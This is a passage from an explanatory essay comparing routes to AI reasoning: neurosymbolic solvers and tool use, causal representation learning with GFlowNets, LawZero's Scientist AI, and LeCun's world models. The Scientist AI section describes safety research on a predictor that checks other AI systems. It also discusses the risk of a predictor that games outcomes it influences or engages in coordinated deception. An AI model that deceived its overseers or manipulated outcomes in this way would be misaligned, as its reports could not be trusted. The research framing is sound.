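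The best-known systems keep the logic in a separate program. Depending on the system, the neural network passes that program a translated problem, a set of probabilities or a proposed step in a proof.

### Translating a problem for a solver

Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, use a language model as a translator. Suppose a user gives such a system the rules of a club and asks whether Ana may vote. The model turns each sentence into a formula:

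| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Everyone who has paid is a member | Paid(x) → Member(x) |
| Only members may vote | MayVote(x) → Member(x) |
| Ana has paid | Paid(ana) |

A solver then replaces x with "ana" and derives Member(ana). It can't derive that Ana may vote, or that she may not, so it returns "unknown". This is correct, because the club might have other conditions for voting.

But if the model writes the second formula the wrong way round, as Member(x) → MayVote(x), the solver will prove that Ana may vote. The proof will be valid, but the answer will still be unjustified. Logic-LM sends the solver's error messages back to the model for another attempt, and LINC translates several times and picks the most common answer. Neither method helps if the model keeps making the same mistake in formulas that the solver can parse.

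Early language models often made such mistakes. According to Scientific American, Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date into Cyc's logical language. The result amazed the Cyc team until they noticed that in one formula the date was touching the object.

Translation has improved since then, but its accuracy still depends heavily on the problem. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared formulas written by language models with correct ones. The F1 score they used is 1 if both formulas allow exactly the same combinations of true and false, and falls if the model's formula allows wrong combinations or excludes right ones. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.963 on logic puzzles told as stories, 0.786 on a set of tasks from neurosymbolic research, and 0.324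 on harder combinatorial problems. They tested only models with downloadable weights, so the strongest commercial models might do better. But they also gave each model a list of the symbols it needed and their meanings, which removed a difficult part of the job.

With detailed descriptions and a convenient programming format, the same model got 16 of the 18 neurosymbolic tasks exactly right. Image classifiers and other networks trained with its formulas were nearly as accurate as those trained with the correct formulas. Of two smaller models, one failed on six of the tasks and the other on seven.

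Once translation works, a solver can help a lot. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 240 legal questions that require two to four inferences in a row. Some are missing one link in the chain, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

| Method | All questions | Questions with a missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Model with chain of thought | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| Model with the relevant rules supplied | 87.9% | 75.8% |
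| Logic-LM | 83.3% | 68.3% |
| Model translates facts, solver derives the answer | 98.8% | 99.2% |

A model reasoning in words tends to skip the gap, which a solver can't do. But the solver's result depends on the translator. Li, Qiu and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which answers only if two translations lead to the same result. With DeepSeek or Qwen as the translator, it scored 7.9 points lower than the better of the two solver-free methods with the same model. These models tended to misread a problem the same way twice, so both translations led to the same wrong answer.

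Contracts written by lawyers were harder. On the ContractNLI test, chain of thought scored about 80%, while Logic-LM scored zero when the group reran it. The scoring counts unanswered questions as errors, so Logic-LM probably rarely produced usable formulas for these documents. The group also tried checking each premise against the contract. For DeepSeek, this held back 63 of the 252 wrong answers on which both translations had agreed, along with 51 correct ones.

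### Giving probabilities to a logic program

A translator has to commit itself to definite statements. With blurry pictures it would be better to pass on the uncertainty, and DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018, does so. The standard example is adding two handwritten digits. A network looks at each picture and gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The logic program contains the rule for addition. If p₁(i) is the probability that the first picture shows the digit i, and p₂ is the same for the second picture, then

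P(sum = 3) = Σ p₁(i) · p₂(3 − i), for i from 0 to 3

Suppose the network gives these probabilities:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second picture | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Four pairs of digits add up to 3, so the program adds up their probabilities:

P(sum = 3) = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.42

The same calculation lets the network learn. The training data includes the sum, 3, but no labels for the individual digits. The pair 1 + 2 contributes 0.36 of the total probability of 0.42. So given that the sum is 3, the probability that the first picture shows a 1 rises from 0.6 to 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86. Training moves the network's estimate in that direction. After training on many pairs of pictures, the network can recognise digits, and engineers can then connect it to a rule for multiplication or for longer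 numbers without retraining it.

Supplying structure in this way can greatly reduce the data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, who worked with Kaelbling at MIT, built a system in which a network recognises objects and a symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told Nature that a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, while hers needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

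LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. The usual technical worry is that a network learns through small adjustments, while a logical statement can only be true or false. Marra and colleagues regard this as a misconception. In the digit example, the probability of the sum changes smoothly as the network's probabilities change, even though addition itself is discrete. Other methods treat the solver as a black box, using it to find symbols consistent with the known answer and then training the network to produce them.

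The amount of computation required is a more serious objection. Two pictures of digits have a hundred possible readings, and ten pictures have ten billion. Addition has a structure that lets it be calculated without going through them all, but many other rules don't, and exact calculation can then become impractical. Marra and colleagues accept this but reject the general claim that such systems can't scale. They point to protein design, where approximate training has handled several thousand interacting amino acids at once. But approximation can reduce accuracy or weaken the guarantees that made logic attractive.

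### Right answers from the wrong symbols

A network can apply a correct rule and still give wrong answers, because it has learned meanings for the symbols that its engineers didn't intend. Suppose the training set contains only pictures of 0 + 1, with the answer 1, and of 2 + 3, with the answer 5. A network that reads every 0 as 1, every 1 as 0, every 2 as 3 and every 3 as 2 will get all these sums right. But it will read 0 + 2 as 1 + 3 and answer 4. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

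Twelve readings fit the two sums. The digits in the first sum can be 0 and 1 in either order. Those in the second can be 0 and 5, 1 and 4, or 2 and 3, also in either order, which makes six possibilities for each reading of the first. Only one of the twelve is right, and the training data don't show which.

Marra and colleagues describe a more realistic case from earlier research. A driving system learns to stop for both red lights and pedestrians. Since both lead to the same action, it may classify pedestrians as red lights. The error does no harm until someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which is allowed to drive through red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

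More varied training data is one remedy. If the training set also includes 0 + 2 with the answer 2, only two of the twelve readings fit the data. One is correct, and the other reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. Labelling a single picture of a 0 would then rule out the wrong one. Labels for the symbols are probably the most dependable remedy, but one attraction of the design was that it didn't need them. A network already trained on images and text can supply the labels, though any errors it makes will carry over. People can also inspect and correct the symbols, provided the symbols stand for things people recognise. Extra rules help too, but may still leave more than one reading.

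A network that can't tell which of two pictures shows a 0 and which shows a 1 should ideally give each possibility a probability of one half. But the addition formula multiplies the probabilities for the two pictures as if they were independent, which gives P(sum = 1) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Being certain of either reading gives 1, so training pushes the network towards certainty, perhaps in the wrong reading. Marra and colleagues note that particular models assume independence, but neurosymbolic systems in general don't have to. Other models let symbols depend on each other, so they can represent that one picture shows a 0 and the other a 1 without deciding which is which.

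### Proposing steps for a formal engine to check

In mathematics a program can check each step of an argument, so a network can make many bad suggestions without spoiling the result. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, works this way. A deduction engine applies the rules of geometry to a diagram and derives everything it can. If this doesn't produce a proof, a language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine tries again.

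For example, suppose triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The model might add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, because AB equals AC, BD equals CD, and they share AD. The engine derives that the triangles are congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal. With a less useful point, the engine would have failed to reach the goal, and the model would have had to add another.

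The model learned to make such suggestions from problems and proofs that a symbolic program had generated. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The best earlier program had solved ten.

AlphaProof covers other areas of mathematics. It writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker verifies every step, and it learns by reinforcement from the proofs that pass. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a second version of AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems, reaching the silver-medal standard. Some solutions took up to three days. People had translated the problems into formal language beforehand, so the result tested proof search more than understanding of the questions.

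Belle and Marcus reasonably count these systems among the main successes of neurosymbolic AI. However, in 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad without a formal engine, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Human graders had to check those proofs, whereas Lean can certify a proof that nobody has read, as long as the formal statement matches the problem.

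### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

In February 2026, Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang, Hong Lu and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University compared a neurosymbolic robot controller with two vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that Apple researchers had earlier used to question whether language models reason. The player moves a stack of pieces from one place to another, one piece at a time, and may never put a larger piece on a smaller one.

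In the neurosymbolic system, neural networks recognise patterns and a symbolic planner works out the moves. Marcus reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that it completed the three-block puzzle in 95% of attempts, against 34% for the better of the two vision-language-action models. On a four-block version it had not seen before, it succeeded in 78% of attempts, while both other models failed. It also used not much more than a hundredth as much energy as they did.

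The neurosymbolic system clearly did better with three blocks. The four-block result is weaker evidence about generalisation than it looks, because the extra block also lengthens the shortest solution from seven moves to 15. A system that completes seven moves 34% of the time would complete 15 equally difficult moves only about 10% of the time, even if it understood the rules perfectly and just dropped a block now and then. By the same calculation, the neurosymbolic system should have succeeded about 90% of the time, so its 78% suggests that the extra block made the puzzle harder for it too.

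The task also suits a planner unusually well, because it has a few sharp rules, a small number of objects and an exact goal. Marcus points out that the Tufts system was purpose-built, and that he wants a general system that can work out the necessary rules for each new situation. The energy comparison has the same limitation, since a specialised planner doesn't have to do the other tasks that a vision-language-action model might be useful for.

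### Whether tool use counts

In 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a code interpreter. The model writes a Python program, the interpreter runs it, and the result becomes part of the model's input. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code repeat this cycle as they run programs, read error messages and edit files.

Marcus regards both as vindication. In his 2025 essay, he quotes François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, who considers a language model with a code interpreter obviously neurosymbolic. He also cites charts from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 showing that the model scored much higher with tools than without. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he bases his case on leaked source code for Claude Code. He describes a 3,167-line file, much of it nested if-then rules with 486 branch points, and concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because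 of scaling.

The leaked file can't support that conclusion by itself. Supporting it would require comparing the same model with and without the surrounding program, and testing an older model inside that program. If the older model did nearly as well as the newer one, Marcus would have a strong case, but he doesn't report such a comparison.

One can also reply to the claim about code interpreters that the network has learned when and how to use them. Marcus writes that companies are "innately building in that capacity, rather than learning it". Companies do build in the interpreter and its connection to the model, but when OpenAI launched o3 in 2025, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model how and when to use tools. The model also writes the program. Marcus was impressed that o3 could fill a crossword grid by running code, and apparently nobody had given it an algorithm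 for crosswords. He also says that models still have trouble deciding which tool to use, and that their code becomes unreliable on unfamiliar problems. Those are weaknesses in what the network has learned, and the interpreter doesn't remove them.

Supporters of neurosymbolic AI don't all define it the same way. Belle and Marcus leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true. D’Avila Garcez counts a model that generates code and has it executed, but not a network merely because it was programmed in Python or reads and writes words. Some such limit is necessary because all software manipulates symbols, so every language model would otherwise count. Marra and colleagues also mention symbolic tools that supervise training. By that broad standard, even R1 relied partly on symbolic AI, because some of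 its training rewards came from running code on test cases, although it can answer without running any code.

The success of code interpreters supports part of Marcus's view. It is often better to have a separate program carry out an exact procedure than to have a network imitate it. That success does not settle whether engineers must also supply the rules of a subject. They did for AlphaGeometry and the addition program, but a Python interpreter contains no knowledge of crosswords or contracts. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that methods based on learning and search have repeatedly beaten systems built on human insight. He told Nature, in the article Scientific American reprinted, that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His objection is much stronger against a hand-written theory of common sense than against a general-purpose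 interpreter.

Marcus wants systems that build explicit models of a situation as they go, which none of the designs above can do in general. He doesn't think that adding an interpreter to a language model will be enough for AGI. Mao hopes for systems that invent their own symbols and rules. Such a system would have the explicit symbols Marcus wants, and Sutton would have little reason to object to them because people wouldn't have crafted them by hand.

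## The view that causal structure must be designed into learning

Mao's hope for systems that invent their own symbols is close to what Bengio has wanted since 2019. He would keep the neural network and its gradual learning. Engineers would shape how the network learns, without writing rules for it, so that it ends up with separate pieces of knowledge about what causes what. Anirudh Goyal and Bengio named this approach in the title of *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020). An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning method that makes it prefer some solutions to others. For example, many image networks apply the same pattern detectors everywhere in a picture, which builds in the assumption that a cat looks much the same wherever it appears.

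The programme adds the causal assumptions that a few high-level variables, such as how ill a patient is, explain most of what matters in raw data, and that each depends directly on only a few others. It also assumes that when conditions change, usually only one or a few of the mechanisms linking the variables have changed.

### Mechanisms that change one at a time

In the hospital example, where doctors gave a drug mostly to severe cases, the records come from three mechanisms. The disease makes some patients sicker than others, doctors decide whom to treat, and patients recover or don't:

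P(severity, drug, recovery) = P(severity) × P(drug | severity) × P(recovery | drug, severity)

If the hospital decides to treat everyone, only the middle factor changes. A network that had learned the factors separately could replace that factor and keep the other two, but one that had learned only to predict recovery from treatment could not safely keep any of what it had learned.

Schölkopf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, call the idea behind this the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one gives no information about the others. They also express this in terms of compression. With each mechanism written as a string of bits, compressing the strings together saves no more space than compressing them separately. The variables can still depend heavily on each other, as severity and recovery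 do.

A companion assumption, sparse mechanism shift, is that small changes in the data usually come from changes in a few of these factors. The 2023 survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* concludes that a good causal representation should consist of independent mechanisms and keep working when the data shift.

Both assumptions are plausible for much of physics but less safe where people are involved. Doctors prescribe a drug partly because they think it works, so their prescribing habits carry some information about its effect. A hospital merger might change the patients, staff and equipment in the same week. The programme therefore depends on a claim about how the world usually changes, which could be true in some fields and false in others.

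### Using the speed of adaptation to find the cause

If changes are sparse, they can reveal which way causation runs. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, use the example of rain and open umbrellas. Suppose that 90% of people have an umbrella open when it rains and 10% when it doesn't, and that a wet season follows a dry one:

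| | Dry season | Wet season |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Chance of an open umbrella if it rains | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance of an open umbrella if it doesn't | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance of an open umbrella overall | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Chance of rain, given an open umbrella | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Chance of rain, given no open umbrella | 0.03 | 0.14 |

A model that treats rain as the cause uses the first three rows and has to relearn one number, while a model that treats umbrellas as the cause uses the last three rows and has to relearn all three. In either season alone, the two models describe the data equally well.

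The difference grows with the number of values each variable can take. Suppose A causes B and each can take ten values. The distribution of A then has 9 free parameters, because the ten probabilities must add up to 1. The distribution of B given A has 10 × 9 = 90. If only the distribution of A changes, the correct model has to relearn 9 parameters. In the reversed model, both P(B) and P(A | B) change, so it has to relearn 9 + 90 = 99. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters to be learned, so the correct model should adapt from fewer examples.

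Bengio, Deleu and their co-authors tested this on artificial data with ten values per variable. They trained both models on a large amount of data, changed the distribution of A, and let the models adapt to new examples. They ran this test 10,000 times, with 100 changes to each of 100 starting distributions. The correct model adapted faster, and the gap was widest during the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough new data, the two models performed equally well.

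A learner can use this gap to work out the direction by itself. It starts with a belief p that A causes B and computes a penalty after each change:

penalty = −log[p × L(A→B) + (1 − p) × L(B→A)]

L is the probability that a model gave to the new examples as it adapted to them. If p starts at 0.5 and the A→B model gave the examples twice the probability that the other model did, Bayes' rule would raise p to 2/3. Gradient descent, the usual method of making small adjustments, moves p in the same direction. Many brief changes are more useful than one long one because the models differ mainly at the start of adaptation. Nobody has to specify what changed. The training signal comes from the shifts that Bengio complained engineers were shuffling away.

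The experiment demonstrates the idea cleanly, but on about the smallest problem that could show it and with the most favourable kind of change. If P(B | A) had changed instead, the correct model would have had to relearn 90 parameters and the reversed one 99, giving the correct model little advantage. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues acknowledge that the gain would be smaller in that case and that the method needs much more testing in other settings.

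### Keeping many causal graphs in play

With more variables, the learner has to choose among causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and no loops. There are 25 such graphs for three variables, 29,281 for five, and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. No program can check every graph for ten variables, and limited data will usually fit many graphs about equally well.

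The 2019 paper suggested keeping a separate probability for every possible arrow. But if these probabilities are independent, they can't express that exactly one of two arrows exists. For example, if A→B and B→A each have a probability of one half, there is a one-quarter chance that both exist, which would form a loop.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Bengio and others introduced in 2021, avoid this by building whole graphs. A GFlowNet assembles an object in steps and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the object with the highest reward, so if three graphs have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, it should settle on the first, while a GFlowNet should produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

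The difficulty is that a program can often build the same object in several orders. A graph with two arrows can get either arrow first, so a naive method would produce it too often. The trajectory balance condition corrects for this. For every path from the empty starting point s₀ to a finished object x,

Z × P_F(s₁ | s₀) × … × P_F(x | sₙ₋₁) = R(x) × P_B(s₀ | s₁) × … × P_B(sₙ₋₁ | x)

P_F is the probability of each building step, and P_B is the probability of each reverse step when taking the object apart at random. R(x) is the object's reward, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible objects. Z times the probability of following a path must equal R(x) times the probability of retracing that path in reverse.

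Adding up both sides over all the paths to x shows why this works. The left side becomes Z times the total probability of producing x. The right side becomes R(x), because taking x apart always follows one of those paths, so the backward probabilities add up to 1. The probability of producing x is therefore R(x)/Z.

A small case has only two possible arrows, A→C and B→C:

| Graph | Reward | Probability |
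|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 1 | 10% |
| A→C only | 2 | 20% |
| B→C only | 3 | 30% |
| Both arrows | 4 | 40% |

From the empty graph, the trained network should stop with probability 0.1, add A→C with probability 0.4, and add B→C with probability 0.5. It should then add the other arrow with probability 0.5 after A→C and 0.4 after B→C. The path to both arrows that starts with A→C satisfies the condition, because 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 and 4 × 0.5 = 2. The path that starts with B→C also gives 2 on each side. The two paths have a total probability of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which matches the table.

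In practice Z is unknown, so the network learns it along with the step probabilities. Training samples paths and penalises the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. According to *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023), if the backward probabilities are fixed, this penalty has a unique minimum, at which the network samples from the target distribution. *Trajectory balance* (2022) reports faster and better training than with earlier conditions, which compared neighbouring steps and passed information about a reward back only one step at a time. However, sampling long paths can make the training signal noisier.

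To apply this to causes, one sets the reward of a graph G to P(data | G) × P(G), its fit to the data times its prior plausibility. Dividing by the total over all graphs gives the posterior probability, P(G | data). *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DAG-GFlowNet, a system that uses this reward. It starts with no arrows and adds one at a time, excluding any that would close a loop.

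Every graph along the way is itself a complete candidate, so DAG-GFlowNet can use a condition on single steps. As *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) restates it, for a step from graph G to a graph G′ with one more arrow,

R(G′) × P_B(G | G′) × P(stop | G) = R(G) × P(G′ | G) × P(stop | G′)

In the small example, adding A→C to the empty graph gives 2 × 1 × 0.1 on the left and 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 on the right, which both equal 0.2.

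In the hospital example, keeping both causal graphs is more useful than choosing a single best guess. The drug raises recovery by 10 percentage points if severity came before treatment, and lowers it by 14 if severity was an effect of the drug. Both graphs fit the records perfectly, so if they were equally plausible beforehand, each keeps a probability of one half no matter how many patients the hospital adds. If a method returned only one graph, the doctor would accept or reject the drug for no good reason. With both, she can see that she needs to find out whether severity came before treatment or resulted from it.

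Deleu, Góis and their co-authors tested DAG-GFlowNet on simulated and real data, including data from interventions. The problems were either discrete or linear-Gaussian, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus bell-shaped noise. Experiments with such methods have typically involved tens of variables. That is enough for some questions about genes or proteins, but far fewer than the number of things a reader must already know about to follow a newspaper article. The guarantee also applies only to a fully trained network. When there are 10¹⁸ possible graphs, training visits only a minute fraction of them, and the network may never find a good graph that is unlike the ones visited.

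### When the variables themselves are hidden

DAG-GFlowNet takes a table whose columns are already meaningful variables. In an image, no single pixel represents a variable such as how ill a patient looks. Causal representation learning tries to find both the variables and the causal links between them, but there is a mathematical limit to what it can learn from passive observation.

Imagine pictures of discs that vary in size and brightness. The two vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now define two other variables:

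u = (size + brightness)/√2

v = (size − brightness)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent, and they follow the same bell curves as size and brightness. A network could describe every picture just as accurately with u and v as with size and brightness. But u and v are the wrong variables for predicting the effects of interventions, since changing u alone alters both the size and the brightness of the disc. More pictures won't help distinguish the two descriptions, because both predict exactly the same pictures.

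In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Any set of two or more independent factors has infinitely many alternatives that thoroughly mix those factors yet produce the same data. Recovering the true factors without labels therefore requires assumptions about the data or the learning method. A larger network doesn't remove this requirement, although it may happen to have a helpful bias.

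Several kinds of extra information can restore recovery:

- Interventions on one factor at a time. If someone turns a dial that changes only the brightness, the description in terms of u and v has to explain it as two simultaneous changes.
- Pairs of pictures of the same scene before and after a small change, which work for much the same reason.
- Assumptions about the distributions. If size and brightness were spread evenly over a range, the data would fill a square. Turning a square by 45 degrees makes a diamond, in which one coordinate limits the other, so u and v would no longer be independent. This works if the data are a linear mixture of the factors, but not for arbitrary mixtures.

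Even then, the learner usually can't recover the factors' original order or scale, so one of its variables may track brightness but have no label and use arbitrary units.

Sparse mechanism shift is most useful here. If real changes usually affect one mechanism, a learner can prefer the description in which changes look small. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues tried this with an encoder, the part of a model that turns raw data into variables, and found that the correct encoder did better on their adaptation measure. Their artificial data satisfied the assumption by design, but with real video, nobody may know how many causes a given change affected.

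### Learning from simulated causal problems

CausalPFN and Do-PFN, both from 2025, put the causal assumptions into the training data and use a transformer to do the inference. A simulator generates a huge number of small artificial worlds, such as hospitals, with randomly chosen mechanisms. Since these mechanisms are known, the simulator can produce both the records an observer would see and the result of an intervention. The transformer learns to predict the result from the records. Given a table of real data, it then estimates the effect of a treatment in a single pass, without further training.

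This approach takes most of its causal assumptions from the simulator. At best, the network averages over the simulated worlds that could have produced the records, weighted by how common they were in training. Suppose that severity precedes treatment in 90% of the simulated hospitals that fit the drug table and results from it in the other 10%. The best single estimate of the drug's effect is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−14) = 7.6 percentage points. With an even split, the estimate would be −2, so the same records can make the drug look helpful or harmful depending on how the simulator is set up.

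CausalPFN trains on simulated worlds where the recorded variables are sufficient to correct for differences between treated and untreated patients, so its users have to judge whether that holds for their data. Do-PFN trains on a wider variety of causal structures and doesn't need the user to supply a causal graph. CausalPFN did better on average than specialised estimators on standard benchmarks, and Do-PFN estimated effects accurately in mostly synthetic case studies. These results are encouraging, but the true effect of a treatment is rarely known outside an experiment, so researchers generate many of the benchmark outcomes by computer. Real data may break the simulator's assumptions in ways that these benchmarks don't.

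### Scientist AI

Bengio's work has moved from tables to language. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build what he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal, describes a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty explicitly. Scientist AI is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals, and LawZero wants to use it for research and to check the actions of other AI systems.

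The main component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with the answer 0.05. A language model instead produces probabilities for the next piece of text. If the internet filled with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, a model trained to continue text would become more likely to repeat the claim.

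LawZero's remedy is to rewrite the training data so that claims come with their sources, which *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls contextualization. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true, and the shape of the Earth becomes a hidden variable for the system to infer. The Predictor would then use flat-Earth pages to learn about the people who wrote them. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of running code can enter the data as facts.

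A second network, the Explainer, proposes explanations in ordinary language. The Predictor estimates the probability of each one and averages its answers using those probabilities as weights. For example, if the question is whether treating every patient would raise recovery, the Explainer might propose that the hospital recorded severity before treatment. If the Predictor gives this explanation a probability of 0.8, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 if the explanation is true and 0.05 if it is false, the overall probability of "yes" is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. The system can show the explanation along with this probability.

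*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the Predictor's direct answer to system 1 and the Explainer's arguments to system 2. The Explainer's output resembles a chain of thought, except that the Predictor assigns a probability to each statement and those probabilities determine the answer. In R1, the steps are not graded. Like a GFlowNet over causal graphs, the design is meant to weigh several explanations instead of committing to one.

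Training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. LawZero illustrates the reason with a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the match. He predicts well, but only because he can affect the result. The 2026 safety paper contains a theorem that bounds the chance of training a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those that fit the data about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the safety case depends on R and C both being small. To support this, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that coordinated deception should be rare.

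The claim about accuracy matters more for reasoning, and it has large gaps. The safety paper states what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. Its accuracy results apply in the limit of ample data and computation. It also assumes that "X is true" will usually be the best explanation of many people saying X, because one fact can account for many statements. That seems right for the boiling point of water but doubtful for a popular myth, and the paper leaves the assumption for experiments to confirm. Fornasiere and colleagues add that it is an open problem to get accurate answers to the counterfactual questions they want to use in training.

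By late 2026, LawZero had published the design, the safety argument and some experiments on existing language models. In one experiment, described on LawZero's research page, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect which sentence researchers had disturbed in their internal processing. In July NVIDIA donated computing to train and evaluate the core components, as LawZero (2026) announced in *LawZero advances safe-by-design AI with support from NVIDIA*, and BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports government funding of 300 million Canadian dollars. But LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, so the case for Scientist AI still rests mainly on theory.

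### Whether scaling has overtaken the programme

While this programme went from two variables to tens, language models without designed causal structure went from GPT-2 to reasoning models that win medals in mathematics. Bengio told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers"*, that progress towards intelligent machines had gone "beyond our expectations". Sutton's argument against hand-made symbols seems to apply here too, since people also chose to build in a preference for sparse graphs. Even CausalPFN and Do-PFN could count in favour of scaling, since they use transformers and a great deal of training data, with no causal graph built into the network itself.

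Supporters of the programme can reply that scale and causal structure solve different problems. If two causal explanations produce identical data, no network, however large, can tell them apart without a further assumption or experiment, and the same is true of size and brightness in the pictures of discs. This is a good reply to anyone who expects more observations of the same kind to be enough. But it doesn't follow that engineers must build the assumption into the learning method, because a language model might learn it from text or a user might state it.

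Comparing the results is also somewhat unfair, because companies have spent far more on language models than anyone has on causal learning. This gap helps explain why the causal learning experiments are small, but it isn't evidence that the methods would work at a larger scale.

LawZero now argues for designed structure mainly on the grounds that systems trained to imitate and please people can't be trusted to report what they believe. It relies less than before on the claim that ordinary networks can't reason. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. If so, Scientist AI should give better-calibrated probabilities than a reasoning model of similar cost, particularly for the effects of actions that nobody has yet tried. LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions, and comparing the two systems directly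 would be the most informative test for the dispute over scaling.

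## The view that language models are the wrong starting point

Scientist AI would still learn much of what it knows from text. LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025 after 12 years as its chief AI scientist, thinks text is a bad place to start. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports an April lecture in which he said today's systems fool people by handling language well but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He especially criticized AI agents, saying almost none can predict the results of their actions.

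LeCun accepts that language models are useful. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he told Wired that they are becoming really good at writing code, but that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". He objects that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a system which writes one word at a time accumulates errors. He thinks reasoning should instead be a search for the actions whose predicted outcomes best meet an objective.

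### How much text leaves out

LeCun likes to compare a chatbot with a small child. A competitive language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, according to TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*, which describes this as nearly all the freely available text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If we assume that her eyes send her brain 2 million bytes a second, she has received

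16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

In July 2026, LeCun argued at a Paris conference that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all online text (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Before the child can read, she has taken in about as much data as the model.

The number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a person sees changes little from one moment to the next, while the sentence "things fall if you let go of them" sums up thousands of observations. Children who are blind from birth receive far less data and still learn to reason. This is stronger evidence against the byte count than against the need for contact with the world, because these children still touch and move things. LeCun's point is more convincing for knowledge that people rarely write down, such as how much a full paper cup bends when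 you squeeze it. Whether text can teach cause and effect in general is a separate question.

### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

LeCun wants to build a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. He describes the action as an "intervention", so the model is meant to answer questions at Pearl's level of "doing".

Much of the next frame of a video is unpredictable, so a network trained to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on details it can't get right. Suppose a leaf moving in the wind makes a pixel black half the time and white half the time. If training penalises the squared error, the best guess is grey, even though the pixel is never grey.

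In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an encoding of the missing part (a set of vectors that describes it) instead of its pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper LeCun co-wrote at Meta, trained such a system on more than a million hours of internet video. Training works as follows:

1. A program cuts a clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, each two frames deep, and hides some of them.
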